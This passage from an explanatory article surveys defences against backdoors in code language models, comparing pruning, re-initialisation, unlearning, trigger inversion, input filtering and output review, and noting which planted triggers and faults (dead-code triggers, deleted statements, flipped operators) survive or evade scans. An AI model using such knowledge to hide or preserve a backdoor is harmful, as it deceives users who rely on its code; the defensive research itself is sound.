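| Repair, shorter functions | 69.1 / 65.8 / 0 | 72.6 / 61.9 / 68.1 | 36.8 / 13.6 / 0 |
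| Repair, longer functions | 92.7 / 66.3 / 0 | 73.4 / 70.7 / 72.8 | 62.6 / 44.4 / 4.5 |
| Description to Java | 80.5 / 74.0 / 0 | – | 12.8 / 10.1 / 0 |

Pruning lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points on average, so most of the backdoor remained. Its effect on classification was just as uneven. The success rate of one clone-detection attack fell from 99.32% to 69.54%, while that of the attack aiming for the opposite label stayed at about 99%. Both defect-detection attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. Pruning more layers might remove more of the backdoor, but it could also damage the model more.

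Re-initialisation almost eliminated inserted loops and changed operators but did little to prevent deletions. In Java-to-C# translation, the success rate of deletion attacks rose from 61.29% to 69.56%, which Li and colleagues attribute to chance variation in training. They suspect that the final layers store the parts of the backdoor that make the model write something extra. Deleting a statement requires no new text, so that behaviour may be stored elsewhere.

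The classification backdoor also survived, with success rates between 80% and 100%. This is probably because earlier layers already give all programs with the same trigger nearly the same internal state. A new layer on top then produces nearly the same output for all of them, and fine-tuning attaches a label to that output as before.

It is unclear how much re-initialisation lowers exact match. The paper reports a fall from 66.70% to 56.90% for Java to C# and from 66.00% to 55.90% for C# to Java, but the starting figures are its scores for the backdoored CodeT5. The backdoored PLBART scored 64.60% and 65.20%. If the later figures belong to PLBART, its scores fell by 7.7 and 9.3 points. If all four figures belong to CodeT5, they don't show how the repair in the table affected exact match.

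A less accurate translator will also leave out statements by mistake, which might seem to explain the surviving deletions. For Java to C#, it can't explain them all. If 56.9% of translations are exactly right, at most 43.1% can be missing anything, well below the 69.56% of triggered inputs on which the model dropped the targeted statement. (This assumes that the 56.9% is PLBART's.)

Rachapudi and colleagues report much better results with a repair that first teaches the model something new and then makes it forget. The user trains the suspect model on clean data together with an auxiliary set of questions and answers. In the second phase, the user keeps the clean data in the loss and turns the model's representation of the auxiliary set, $h$, towards the opposite of its starting value $h_0$:

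$$L=L_{\text{clean data}}+1-\cos(h,-h_0).$$

In experiments, existing backdoors disappeared along with the auxiliary material. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, attack success fell from 93.60% to 0.98%, while perplexity on a set of simple stories rose from 5.73 to 6.39. The seven other defences left attack success rates between 13% and 60% across three models.

These tests used question answering, and the researchers planted the backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning. The repair also reused the clean data the models were trained on during the attack, which someone who downloads a stranger's checkpoint won't have. The paper describes two of its three models as 1-billion-parameter versions in the text but as 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions in the results. The method would be worth trying on a backdoored PLBART, but its success rates don't yet apply to code.

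Another option is to fine-tune at an unusually high learning rate. This quickly erased one of PLBART's backdoors, but its effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown.

### Scanning the fine-tuned model

A fine-tuning-activated backdoor can go undetected in every test of the original checkpoint, so the user needs to scan the fine-tuned model too. After fine-tuning, the defect detector has two labels, so the user can try trigger inversion with a method such as EliBadCode.

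Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on backdoors planted through poisoned task data, so the evidence for it doesn't extend to pre-training backdoors. The closest test, by Wei and colleagues, used English. They planted six vectors in each of 12 language models, trained a news-topic classifier on top, and ran PICCOLO, an inversion method for text, 20 times on each model. PICCOLO converged on a candidate in only eight of the 240 runs, and none of the candidates was a planted trigger. With the same number of runs, LMSanitator recovered 33 of the 72 planted vectors, including at least one in every model. Wei and colleagues appear to have trained only the classifier, so this test doesn't show what happens after ordinary fine-tuning.

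There are also specific reasons to doubt that EliBadCode would find the backdoor in PLBART. It searches for names that act as triggers, but the triggers in this attack are dead code. It also relies on one label being much easier to reach than the other, and the PLBART attack has a trigger for each label. If the search did find substitutes for both triggers, the loss would be low for both labels, so neither would stand out.

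#### When a clean model has a trigger

Finding a name that makes the detector label most flawed functions as safe doesn't prove that anyone planted it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran EliBadCode's search on models they had fine-tuned normally on clean data and also found working triggers, which they call natural backdoors. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the best triggers changed to the chosen target.

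| Change | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective to safe | 57.2 | 9.9 | 73.8 |
| Safe to defective | 18.1 | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| One word in a summary to its opposite | 1.3–9.9 | 7.1–22.4 | 1.0–5.2 |
| One symbol in repaired code to its opposite | 2.2–9.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 1.2–3.9 |

A user who flagged any detector in which a name changed more than half of the "defective" labels to "safe" would wrongly flag two of these three clean detectors. A 90% threshold would clear all three, but it could miss real backdoors. Although planted triggers often succeed more than 90% of the time, an inverted trigger may be only a rough substitute for the planted one and succeed less often. Larger models had natural triggers too. In versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with over a billion parameters, the triggers worked 2.6% to 10.4% of the time on summaries.

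Natural backdoors seem to come largely from accidental patterns in the training data. For code search and summaries, Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each code token was associated with the target word. Every trigger they list contained at least one token whose association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing that token weakened the trigger far more than removing any other. In one search test, this removal dropped a triggered snippet from about 31% to 41% of the way down the result list. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other training settings made little difference.

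The user's fine-tuning data can therefore cause a hit even if the checkpoint is clean. To check for this, the user can fine-tune a trusted model on the same data and try the trigger on it. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers often carry over between models fine-tuned on the same data, though they usually become weaker. A trigger that works almost every time on the suspect model and hardly at all on the trusted one is more likely to be planted. This comparison isn't conclusive, because some natural triggers don't carry over.

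The size of the shift a trigger causes in the model's representation may also help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the average function's representation by 7.82 and a natural one by 2.82. The natural trigger caused the larger shift in the first seven of the 12 layers, and the planted trigger did from the eighth onwards. But the planted triggers came from poisoned task data, so a pre-training backdoor may not follow the same pattern.

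An attacker who finds a working trigger can use it to get a flawed function past the detector, so a backdoor is worth removing even if no one planted it. Unlearning reduced the average success rate of natural triggers on defect detection to about 3%, with little effect on accuracy. The other four defences in the study gave inconsistent results. For instance, training with deceptive cross-entropy made CodeBERT more vulnerable, raising the success rate from 37.7% to 47.1%.

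Unlearning removes only the triggers the user has found, so Chen and colleagues restart the search whenever it stops improving and exclude tokens from earlier triggers. On a CodeBERT defect detector, this produced a much more varied set of triggers in about the same time, 15 minutes. Searches on code summarization and repair took roughly four to six hours. But gradient-based inversion cannot reliably recover a trigger that is a loop or another structure that must remain valid code.

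### Filtering inputs

Some backdoors will get past every scan, so the user may also want to check the programs given to the finished model as input. For example, OSeqL and CodePurify look for a piece of code that has an outsized effect on the model's output.

LMSanitator compares only the signs of the numbers when it checks an input against the planted vectors it has recovered. It treats the input as triggered if at least 80% of the signs match, then finds the trigger by removing one short stretch of text at a time until the match disappears.

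For a representation with 768 numbers, the threshold is about 615 matching signs. Random signs would produce about 384 matches, with a standard deviation of 14, so they would almost never reach the threshold. Real representations are less random, but Wei and colleagues found that clean inputs usually matched on less than 70% of the signs and triggered inputs on more than 90%. On four sample settings, the filter lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for ONION.

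They tested 72 combinations of task, model and attack. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 of them and stayed above 15% in five. But before measuring this, they added to the filter any planted vectors their search had missed. They argue that an attacker wouldn't know which vectors a defender had found. Even so, a real filter wouldn't protect against the vectors the search missed.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the user would probably have to run this filter on the unmodified copy of the checkpoint. The filter would not help with the translator.

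### Reviewing outputs

When a model generates code, the user can check that code for planted faults instead of looking for the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest running a separate model that detects or repairs bugs, analysing the code's control flow and data flow, and fuzzing the code (running it on many automatically generated inputs). For code translation, they also suggest building graphs of the program before and after translation and checking the differences against a set of rules. They didn't measure how many planted faults these checks would catch.

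Some planted faults are easier to find than others. An infinite loop makes any test that reaches it time out. A deleted statement should show up when the user compares the structure of the two programs, if each statement has a recognisable counterpart in the translation. Changed operators can be harder to spot. In one example from Li and colleagues, the backdoored PLBART produced `>` instead of `>=`, which changes the result only when the two values are equal. The faulty code would pass a test suite that doesn't cover that case. Fuzzing might reach it, but the user would need something to compare the result with, such as the original Java program's output, to tell that it was wrong.

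The defect detector outputs a single label, so there is no generated code to inspect. Li and colleagues suggest combining the predictions of several models, trained from scratch or fine-tuned from different checkpoints. The protection depends heavily on how the user combines them. Suppose three detectors vote, one is backdoored, and the other two each catch 64% of flawed functions, independently of each other. When a flawed function contains the trigger, the backdoored detector votes "safe", so a majority for "defective" requires both of the others to catch the flaw, which happens only 41% of the time ($0.64^2$).

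If the user instead sends a function for review whenever any detector flags it, the flaw escapes only when both clean detectors miss it, or 13% of the time. This rule also causes more false alarms. The true miss rate may be higher than 13%, because detectors fine-tuned on the same data tend to make the same mistakes and can share natural backdoors.
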